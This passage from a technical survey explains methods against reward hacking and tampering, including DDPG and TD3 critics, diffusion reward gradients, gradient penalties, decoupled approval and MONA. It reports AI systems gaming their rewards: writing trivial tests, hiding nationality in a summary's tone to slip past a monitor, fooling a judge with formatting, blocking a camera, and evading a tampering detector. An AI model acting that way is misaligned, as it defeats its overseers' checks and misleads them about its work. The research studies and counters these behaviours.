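2. The program makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without.
3. It runs the two resulting policies in a simulator and scores them with the current reward model and critic, which it holds fixed during the comparison.
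4. It stores the transition if the policy trained with it scores at least as well. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

If each score is within ε of the policy's true expected return, the comparison can be wrong by at most 2ε, so storing an accepted transition lowers true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the reward model and critic, which must first be trained on data that contains no reward hacking. Without this pretraining, the method hacked as much as the ordinary learner. In the simplest task, 300 pretraining steps were enough in all ten runs.

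Like a TI-considering agent, an agent using this method predicts how learning would change its later behaviour and evaluates the result by its present values. A bad initial reward model can therefore lead either agent to reject the experience that would correct the model. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

They tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. Their rocks-and-diamonds game has a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A robot arm could earn a spurious bonus of 50 by holding still in one small region for 15 steps. The ordinary learners exploited such loopholes. With the method, true performance in all seven tasks was comparable to that of a learner trained on the true reward. For the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

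A simpler baseline did nearly as well as the full method. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after pretraining, trained the policy on its predictions and stored every transition without a check. The baseline matched the learner trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. One of its two failures was in a game where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, but that comparison is unfair because the full method had a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes. The evidence that the check itself helps therefore comes mainly from the second failure, in a game where a supervisor is sometimes absent. The baseline failed in nine of ten runs of that game, while the full method succeeded.

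The check also had to compare policies many gradient steps apart. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single step, they could not reliably detect hacking, because one step barely changes the policy. By the time behaviour shifts, the critic and reward model have already learned to score the hack highly. Even with enough steps, the method can't reject a hack that the reward model scored highly from the start, such as collecting boosts in a boat race instead of finishing it.

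Freezing a reward model stops the policy from changing it but leaves its errors in place. In one run with a four-legged robot, the policy found such errors. The predicted return rose far above anything the robot could have earned, while the robot's true performance collapsed.

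## Policies trained by differentiating through a reward model or critic

When a neural network scores a policy's outputs, the policy can be trained using the pathwise gradient through that network. The designer has to prevent the policy's update from changing the scorer's parameters. Even then, training pushes the policy toward higher scores just as readily when those scores are wrong as when they are right.

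Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used method of this kind, in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They wanted to control simulated robots, whose actions are forces at the joints. Q-learning has to find the best action in every state, which is easy when the actions are a few button presses but hard when they are forces at the joints of an arm. Seven joints with only three settings each allow 3⁷ = 2,187 actions, and three settings are too coarse for fine control.

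DDPG trains a policy network μ(s; θ) to output an action that the critic Q(s, a; w) scores highly. By the chain rule,

∂Q/∂θ = (∂Q/∂a) · (∂μ/∂θ), at a = μ(s; θ).

∂Q/∂a gives the change in the action that would raise the critic's estimate, and ∂μ/∂θ converts it into a change in the policy's parameters, θ. The critic learns separately from recorded rewards, using targets that change slowly. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* explains that the policy step changes only θ and treats the critic's parameters, w, as constants.

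### A critic that the policy can edit

A critic with one weight, Q = w·a, shows why w has to stay constant. Suppose there is one state, the action a lies between −1 and 1, and the reward is −a. The best action is then −1, and the critic is correct when w = −1.

The policy's loss is −w·a, the negative of the critic's score for action a. If gradient descent on this loss may change both w and a, then a changes at the rate w and w changes at the rate a. Neither rate depends on the reward. Starting from a = 0.5 and w = 0, w rises and pushes a up, which makes w rise faster. The action ends at 1, the worst one available, and the critic's score for it grows without limit.

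Training the critic on real rewards at the same time doesn't repair this. Let the critic also minimise ½(Q − r)², where r is the reward for the policy's current action, and let w receive both gradients with equal weight. Then w changes at the rate

a − a²(w + 1).

From the same start, a still climbs to 1, where w changes at rate −w and so settles at 0. The critic is then flat, and the policy stays at the worst action. A stop-gradient on w in the policy's loss removes the first a from the expression for w's rate of change. The weight then falls to −1, and the policy moves to the best action.

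| Critic trained on rewards? | Policy's loss may change | Final action | Critic's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | a and w | 1 | Grows without limit | −1 |
| Yes | a and w | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Yes | a only | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the score is exactly 1 too high because the weight receives the gradient of Q − ½(Q − r)². That expression is largest at Q = r + 1 for any reward r.

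Programs usually prevent this by leaving the critic's parameters out of the policy's optimiser. The problem can still occur when the two networks share weights, as in an image-generation experiment described below.

### Following the critic's errors

The critic's estimate is Q = Q* + e, where Q* is the true value and e is the error. With w held constant, the policy follows the slope of Q* plus the slope of e. Even a small error can have a steep slope. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(1000a), where a is the action, never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, which can exceed the slope of Q*.

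Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that updating a policy along a critic's gradient leads to overestimation. They compare two small updates of the same length to the same policy. The first follows the critic's gradient, as in training, and the second follows the gradient of the true value. The policy from the first update has an estimated value at least as high as the second's, but its true value is no higher. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy's value, it must overestimate the first's or, at best, match it.

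"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" compared the DDPG critic's average estimates with the returns the policy earned on two simulated walking robots, and found that the critic clearly overestimated them. A second test, on one of the robots, varied how quickly the target network tracked the critic. With a fixed policy, the critic reached similar estimates at every speed. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge. The failure therefore came from the interaction between the two, as the policy shifted toward actions the critic overrated and the critic then used those ratings in its own targets.

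Their method, TD3, makes three changes to DDPG:

- It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. The policy climbs only one of them, so an error has to appear in both to raise the target.
- It updates the policy once for every two critic updates.
- It adds a little random noise to the action in the target, which averages a narrow peak in the estimate with its surroundings.

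Taking the lower estimate can make the critic underestimate the value of actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this to overestimation because the policy avoids underrated actions, so their estimates spread less. The table gives average returns after a million steps.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG with TD3's network and settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
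| TD3 without the lower of two estimates | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

The second critic made no useful difference on HalfCheetah, but on Ant it accounted for most of the improvement.

A DDPG or TD3 critic can also be corrected during training. If the policy tries an overrated action, the environment returns a low reward, and the critic learns from it. A reward model frozen before policy training never gets that correction.

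### Gradients through an imagined world

A world-model agent learns to predict its environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences. In Dreamer, which *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced, the gradient runs from the value estimates back through the imagined states to the policy. The world model stays fixed during policy updates for the same reason that the critic's parameters w do in DDPG. Otherwise, the policy's loss could change the world model so that it predicts higher rewards. The policy can still exploit the world model's errors, and those errors affect its gradient, as the critic's do.

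DreamerV2, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), represents imagined states with discrete categories, and sampling them is not differentiable. It therefore treats the sampling step as having a slope of one, as the JAX tutorial did for rounding. The resulting gradient has little noise but is biased. The policy's objective can mix it with a score-function gradient in any proportion. On Atari games, the score-function gradient alone worked substantially better, so DreamerV2 uses only that gradient there, whereas the original Dreamer relied entirely on pathwise gradients.

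### Image generators tuned on reward gradients

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of, say, 50 steps. Every step is differentiable, and so are reward models that predict which of two images people would prefer. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a method that sends the reward's gradient back through the finished image to the generator's parameters. AlignProp, which appeared at about the same time, shares its core idea, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025).

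The full gradient passes through the network 50 times and can explode. Clark and colleagues therefore placed a stop-gradient K steps before the end, so that only the last K steps contribute to the gradient. DRaFT-LV, a variant with K = 1, reduces noise in the gradient by averaging it over several noisy copies of the finished image. ReFL, an older method, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image in a single step, and differentiates only through that prediction. The table gives scores on HPSv2, the reward model that all these versions were trained on.

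| Steps that receive the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |
| Last 1, averaged (DRaFT-LV) | 0.354 |
| One random late step (ReFL) | 0.343 |

This stop-gradient helps the generator optimise the reward model more effectively by discarding the unstable part of the gradient, but it does not protect the reward model.

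Clark and colleagues also tried a DDPG-style method. Its critic scored unfinished images by first using the policy's own network to remove their remaining noise in one step, so the policy's parameters appeared inside the critic. Clark and colleagues had to apply a stop-gradient to that copy of the network to keep it from interfering with the policy's training. Otherwise, the policy could have raised its score by changing how the critic removed noise, much as the policy in the one-weight example changed w.

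Reward hacking occurred even though the reward model's weights were frozen. When Clark and colleagues trained on an aesthetic score with 45 animal prompts, the images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Randomly disabling 95% of the scorer's units did not help. A bonus for variety made the images more diverse but lowered their aesthetic score. In other experiments, a reward for images that are hard to compress produced an octopus with more than eight arms, and a reward for getting a classifier to label other animals as cats gave those animals cat-like textures but left their shapes unchanged.

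A second reward model roughly measures how much of the gain is real. Training DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084, while training it on PickScore, another model of human preferences, raised that score by only 0.018. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since the two models learned from different people's choices, but some probably comes from fitting one model's quirks.

### What limited the hacking

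Clark and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on top of the frozen original generator. Multiplying these weights by a number below 1 moves the generator back towards the original. They trained on HPSv2, evaluated with PickScore, and found that this scaling preserved quality better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty mainly changes how fast reward hacking develops. Runs with and without the penalty looked similar at similar rewards. Training on several rewards at once delayed hacking but did not prevent it.

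*Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes reward hacking to sending the same reward back through every denoising step. This can't be the whole explanation, because Clark and colleagues' generators also lost variety and realism when the gradient reached only the last step.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give a wrong answer. They define a reward model's sharpness at an image x as

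r(x) − min r(x + ε), over all small changes ε.

Sharpness is large when a slight change can greatly lower the score. While a generator was trained on HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with the scores from two other preference models, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). Both sharpness and quality can drift during training, so these correlations do not prove that sharpness causes reward hacking.

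Kim and Sim's remedy computes the reward's gradient after moving both the image and the generator's weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. Training then favours images whose scores stay high after the move. With AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary training raised HPSv2.1, the trained reward, from 23.6 to 24.9, while PickScore fell from 20.6 to 20.2. With the remedy, the scores reached 32.0 and 21.5. Because the trained reward rose far more with the remedy, the remedy must also have made optimisation easier. ReFL improved both scores without the remedy, and adding it brought only a small further gain. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to judge the images, but they consider that too few to be conclusive.

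Other recent results are more favourable to reward gradients. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on three newer image generators. After 250 to 300 updates of training on HPSv2.1, every method had improved every generator on all four scoring models not used in training. The best method on one generator, FLUX.1-dev, also raised its score from 63.3 to 69.9 on a separate test of whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Short training probably helped. The four scoring models may also share some of HPSv2.1's errors, but the gain on the object test is harder to explain by shared errors.

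Their comparison also shows how a stop-gradient can make a reward's slope misleading. An earlier method, LeapAlign, approximates the long denoising process by two large jumps, which end at an image x̂ instead of the real image x. It gives the reward model

x̂ + sg(x − x̂),

which has the value of x but the slope of x̂. The reward model reports how to improve x, and the update applies this advice to x̂. Wang and colleagues observed that the reward could collapse when the two images were far apart. Two of their own methods avoid the gap by replaying the original steps exactly and letting gradients through only a few of them.

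### How much the slope is worth

Score-function training can exploit the same errors, but it learns less about them from each query. Suppose an output consists of d numbers and the score is linear, f(x) = c·x. The policy samples x by adding bell-curve noise σε to its average output. One pathwise query returns the gradient c exactly. A score-function query, after subtracting the average score, returns

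(c·ε)ε.

This estimate also averages to c, but its variance is (d + 1)|c|². Averaging d + 1 queries reduces the typical error to the size of the gradient itself, which takes about 10,000 queries for an output of d = 10,000 numbers.

Measured advantages are smaller but still large. Clark and colleagues maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a score-function method that needed 50,000 reward queries to reach 7.4 on the ten-point scale. In robot control, TD3's best average return after a million steps was 9,637 on HalfCheetah and 4,372 on Ant, compared with 1,795 and 1,083 for PPO, which uses score-function gradients. TD3 also reuses old data, so following the critic's slope doesn't explain the whole gap. Fujimoto and colleagues' tuned DDPG also followed the critic's slope, but it did worse than PPO on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. On those tasks, following the slope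 beat PPO only once TD3 had controlled the critic's overestimation.

For the same noisy policy and the same score, the pathwise and score-function gradients have the same average, so score-function training can also end up hacking the reward model. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of score-function methods for image generators, describes scores that keep rising late in training while artefacts appear and colours become oversaturated. The speed comparisons above don't show whether pathwise training gives worse images at a given score or only reaches the same bad images sooner.

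### Gradient regularisation

Language models write in discrete words, so developers usually train them with score-function gradients. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on school mathematics, with a language model of the same size as the judge. Although the judge could see the correct answers, the policy's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without any penalty. In similar runs, a smaller policy fooled the judge by adding excess brackets and inventing formatting tags.

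Instead of adding a KL penalty, they penalise the length of the policy gradient. If J is the average score, training maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength. The penalty favours flat optima, where small parameter changes barely affect the score. To estimate the penalty's own gradient, the program computes ∇J, moves the parameters a short distance along it, computes ∇J again and compares the two. In one experiment this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

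The reason to expect a flat optimum to be more trustworthy is that similar answers should deserve similar rewards. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers. Two answers within distance δ can then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the reward model puts their scores more than K apart, with K greater than Lδ, it must be wrong about how strongly people prefer one to the other. Let P be the probability that two answers sampled from the policy form such a pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's loss at predicting preferences exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

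2(S(K) − S(Lδ))² · P,

where S is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.62, so the excess is at least 0.13P. They also prove that flatter optima allow a smaller upper limit on P. That proof assumes continuous actions with bell-curve noise, so it does not apply directly to text.

The experiments with text agree with the theory. When a one-billion-parameter model learned to summarise posts, the reward model's errors on the policy's current summaries fell as the gradient shrank. In the mathematics runs, the gradient grew as hacking began. For instruction following, the table gives the percentage of answers preferred to a reference answer, and for mathematics, the percentage of correct answers.

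| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics, fixed rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
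| Mathematics, fixed rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The gradient penalty did best in every row, and its lead was largest with the judge that the policy could fool. The models were small, however, and most of the larger ones had only one run per setting. The theory's assumption also fits mathematics poorly, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty may favour a region where the reward model is wrong but flat. The same limit applies to TD3's noisy targets and Kim and Sim's perturbed images, which also reduce narrow peaks. Suppose a scorer's error is a bell-shaped bump of height 1, and training averages the score over bell-curve noise of width 0.1. A bump of width 0.01 shrinks to a height of about 0.1, but one of width 1 shrinks only to 0.995. If a reward model overrates oversaturated colours in almost every picture,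 its error is wide, and smoothing will leave it nearly intact.

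## Feedback that arrives as a number: decoupled approval and myopic training

Unlike a reward model's score, a person's rating or a pass/fail result is a number with no gradient for a stop-gradient to block. Training can still use the number, for example in a score-function gradient or as a Q-learning target. If the policy can raise the number by tampering, every tampering action it samples gets a high score and becomes more likely.

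The designer can still remove this pressure by changing which actions each number reinforces. DeepMind researchers have developed two ways to do this. In decoupled approval, the policy takes one action but learns from feedback about another. MONA prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions.

### Feedback that the policy can corrupt

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the learner receives the true reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) drops this assumption. In one example, a personal assistant learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user becomes easier to satisfy and the ratings rise, although the user might never have agreed to this beforehand.

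They model such cases as a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, in which each step works as follows:

1. In state s, the policy takes an action a and also sends the supervisor a query k, such as "how good would this action be?"
2. The supervisor's true answer is d = δ(s, k).
3. The action changes the state to s′.
4. The learner receives c(s′, k, d), where c is the corruption function.

The designer chooses the feedback function δ, but c depends on how the world works. A separate true reward function defines the task. Researchers use it to evaluate the policy, but the learner never receives it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the queried action is always the action taken and the true feedback is the reward.

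### Asking about a different action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues use approval as the feedback. Unlike a reward, which scores what has just happened, approval scores an action by everything the supervisor expects to follow from it. Because the supervisor already considers these consequences, training can be myopic, reinforcing each action only for its own approval and ignoring all later feedback.

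Myopic training doesn't stop an action from inflating its own approval. The supervisor could prevent this by rating every action before the policy takes it, but then the policy would have to wait for a rating at every step. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait. The program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The policy takes the first, a, and asks about the second, k. The update uses only k:

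θ ← θ + α · c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) · ∇log π(k | s).

If k were always the same as a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient.

Now suppose that corruption adds an amount b(s′), which depends on the next state but not on the query. The average update in state s is then proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term is a product of two averages because s′ depends on a, which is independent of k. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero, so the term vanishes. The remaining term is the update that uncorrupted feedback would give.

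In ordinary training, k equals a, and the corruption contributes E[b(s′) ∇log π(a | s)], which is the gradient of the average corruption with respect to θ. Sampling k and a independently removes this term, just as a stop-gradient removes the corresponding term from a differentiable objective.

### Working and tampering

Suppose a policy chooses between working and tampering with equal probability. The supervisor gives working an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever approval is reported. The policy stores one number per action, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that action more likely. At equal probabilities, the derivative of log π with respect to the tampering logit is +0.5 for tampering and −0.5 for working.

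In ordinary training, the policy receives feedback of 1 when it works, which changes the tampering logit by −0.5, and 5 when it tampers, which changes the logit by +2.5. The average update is +1.0, so the policy learns to tamper. (These updates leave out the learning rate.)

Decoupled approval has four equally likely cases:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Reported approval | Update to the tampering logit |
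|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 6 | −3.0 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 5 | +2.5 |

The average is −0.25, the same as with honest reports, so the policy learns to work. Tampering still inflates the reports, but it inflates those about working as much as those about tampering.

The corruption cancels only on average, so it still adds noise. In this example, the standard deviation of a single update is about 1.95, compared with 0.25 for honest reports. Averaging that noise down to the same level would take about 60 times as many samples.

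Decoupled approval also doesn't penalise tampering as such. If the supervisor failed to recognise tampering and gave it the same approval as working, the average update would be zero, so training would favour neither action. Uesato and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that need the supervisor to spot tampering, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what the supervisor knows about the corruption.

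### When the corruption depends on the query

The proof fails if an action can specifically raise its own reported approval. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. Suppose tampering adds 5 only when the policy also asks about tampering. The reported approval in the third row of the table is then 1 instead of 6, and the update is −0.5. The average update over the four cases becomes +0.375, so the policy learns to tamper despite the decoupling.

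If the policy tampers with probability p, the average update in this case is

p(1 − p)(5p − 1),

which is positive only when p is above 0.2. A policy that starts below that threshold still tends to learn to work, because it rarely takes the tampering action and asks about it in the same step. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee of this kind holds more generally when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they don't prove it.

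Other violations do less damage. If tampering replaces every report with a fixed 5, the average update is −0.125, half as strong as with honest reports but still in the right direction.

The personal assistant is a harder case. A user who has become hooked on games will probably give higher approval to queries about games, so the corruption depends on the query. Myopic training gives the assistant no credit for creating the habit, but once the habit exists, training will teach the assistant to encourage it.

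Supervision is also difficult with this method, because the supervisor has to foresee the long-term effects of actions that the policy may never take. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval and leave open how to obtain it from people.

### Moving the blocks that carry the reward

REALab is also the name of the simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built to make tampering measurable. Feedback passes through registers rather than a separate reward channel. Each register consists of two blocks whose positions encode a number, and the agent can pick up and move these blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other also corrupts every later reading.

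Uesato and colleagues used a task in which small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Approval came from a network trained on secure rewards, meaning true rewards the agent could not alter. The network was not trained to avoid the registers.

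| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
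| Imitation, with secure feedback | 8% | 14.0 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers, carried them off and ignored the apples. Agents trained on approval without decoupling mostly collected apples, but they tampered with registers they passed on the way. Decoupling cut this opportunistic tampering by more than half for Q-learning and by two thirds for the policy gradient. The decoupled policy gradient tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

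Most of the improvement over standard training therefore came from switching to myopic approval, not from decoupling. For the policy gradient, decoupling raised the return by only 0.3, which is within the variation between the two training runs behind each result. The approval network had also learned to do the task well beforehand, which would be hard to match with human supervisors.

Before the policy trained against it, the tampering detector caught every tampering episode by a separately trained agent. During training, the policy learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

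In another task, where the approval network had learned to avoid tampering, every approval-based agent tampered in 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard training. Decoupling matters most when the supervisor overlooks tampering. In tests on 1,000 small random environments with large corruptions, the policy gradient achieved at least 80% of the approver's return in every environment with decoupling, but in only 35% of them without it.

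### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Independent sampling is not enough for every learning rule. Uesato and colleagues tested Q-learning in an environment with two actions. The good action has an approval of 1, while the corrupting action has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever approval is reported. Over 100 runs with random starting values, they counted the runs in which the learner preferred the good action for more than 80% of training. Ordinary Q-learning on approval never did, and decoupled Q-learning did in only 15% of runs.

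The cause is that a Q-learner updates an action's value only when it queries that action. Suppose the policy currently favors the corrupting action. Reports are then about 10 for that action and 11 for the good one, but the good action's value rises slowly because the policy rarely queries it. When that value overtakes the corrupting action's, the policy switches to the good action and the corruption stops. The policy now queries the good action often, and its value quickly falls towards 1. The policy rarely queries the corrupting action, whose value stays at about 10, so the policy soon switches back.

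The action and the query are independent at each step, but they are correlated over the whole of training because both depend on a changing policy. The policy gradient avoids this problem because the corruption cancels under the current policy at every step.

The correction divides the learning rate by the probability of the query, so rare queries cause larger updates. On average, the corruption then shifts both values by the same amount, and Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between them converges to the difference in true approval. With the correction, 98% of runs met the 80% standard. In the apple task, leaving out the correction raised tampering from 12% to 19%. Even with it, decoupled Q-learning tampered twice as often as the decoupled policy gradient, possibly because the correction works less well with neural networks.

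### Keeping later rewards away from earlier actions

Some reward hacks take several steps, none of which would increase reward on its own. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent these hacks even when the supervisor can't recognise them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In an ordinary policy gradient, the log-probability of each action is multiplied by all the rewards that follow it. For an episode that ends at step T, the update is

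Σᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · (rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T).

An action that prepares a hack therefore gets credit when the hack pays off. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval, Aᵢ, of the current action:

Σᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · (rᵢ + Aᵢ).

The approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be later, and the overseer must make it without seeing what actually happens. The program cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each reward and runs the usual update. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

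The path test for causal influence diagrams gives the same result. An ordinary agent's action can raise its score through every later state and reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent's action has no path to its score through later states. The agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, because MONA doesn't decouple the action taken from the action scored. Decoupling alone wouldn't remove this incentive, because the immediate reward rᵢ comes from the environment, which can't score an action the policy didn't take.

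### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward could reinforce the first step.

In the programming environment, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher observed reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on hidden, high-quality tests. The prompts included statements that the model was a bad programmer and should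 write an incorrect solution. This was meant to leave room for improvement, but it may have affected what the model learned.

The loan environment is a cleaner test because the highest honest score is known. The model must summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalises references to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the "correct" decision matches nationality every time but matches the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

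MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor almost never found a violation. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally but called for "careful consideration" of an English teacher's identical finances. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, this model's score fell sharply and MONA's did not.

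The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for every other step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole and get a total reward of nearly 2.

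Here the approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended. With perfect approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon, so that rewards from more future steps counted, the agent began to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent still performed well without hacking at some horizons.

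### Where the approval comes from

The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens after the action. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of a real attempt. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the summary's approval. Training could not change the frozen copy, but the summary's tone could still influence its decision, so the model being trained again learned to signal nationality through tone.

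An overseer who relies on forecasts can end up approving the same hack if the forecaster is too good at predicting rewards. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve a summary that contains the hack.

They describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether an action would help the overseer finish the task personally, which rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. A less restrictive option is to judge whether the action would help the agent, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have devised. At the other end, the overseer waits for the final reward and passes it back to each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

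### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval is perfect, meaning that it equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn after the action. If the approval instead equals the future reward that some expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on imitation.

With a real overseer, MONA will usually earn less observed reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in Go. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have struggled to learn it. Missing such a move would have no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is unreliable, a move that no expert understands could just as well be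 a reward hack.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do serious harm. An agent may also happen to take the first step of a longer hack because that step looks good for some other reason. An outer loop that selects whole policies by their total reward could restore the incentive that MONA removes.

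Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in those systems. They intended the method for later systems whose plans people can't follow.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

The Camera Dropbox results used approval computed from the correct solution, which a real designer wouldn't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to learn the approval from examples instead. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

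| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they are not an independent replication. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses a table of values instead of a neural network.

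The last row is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and it usually failed at the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might teach it to do the task or to block the camera. Heath also ran most settings only once, and none of the experiments used the two language-model environments.

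## Outer loops and signals that are themselves learning

Selecting whole policies by their results can restore an incentive that MONA keeps out of the inner update. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out when an outer loop does this.

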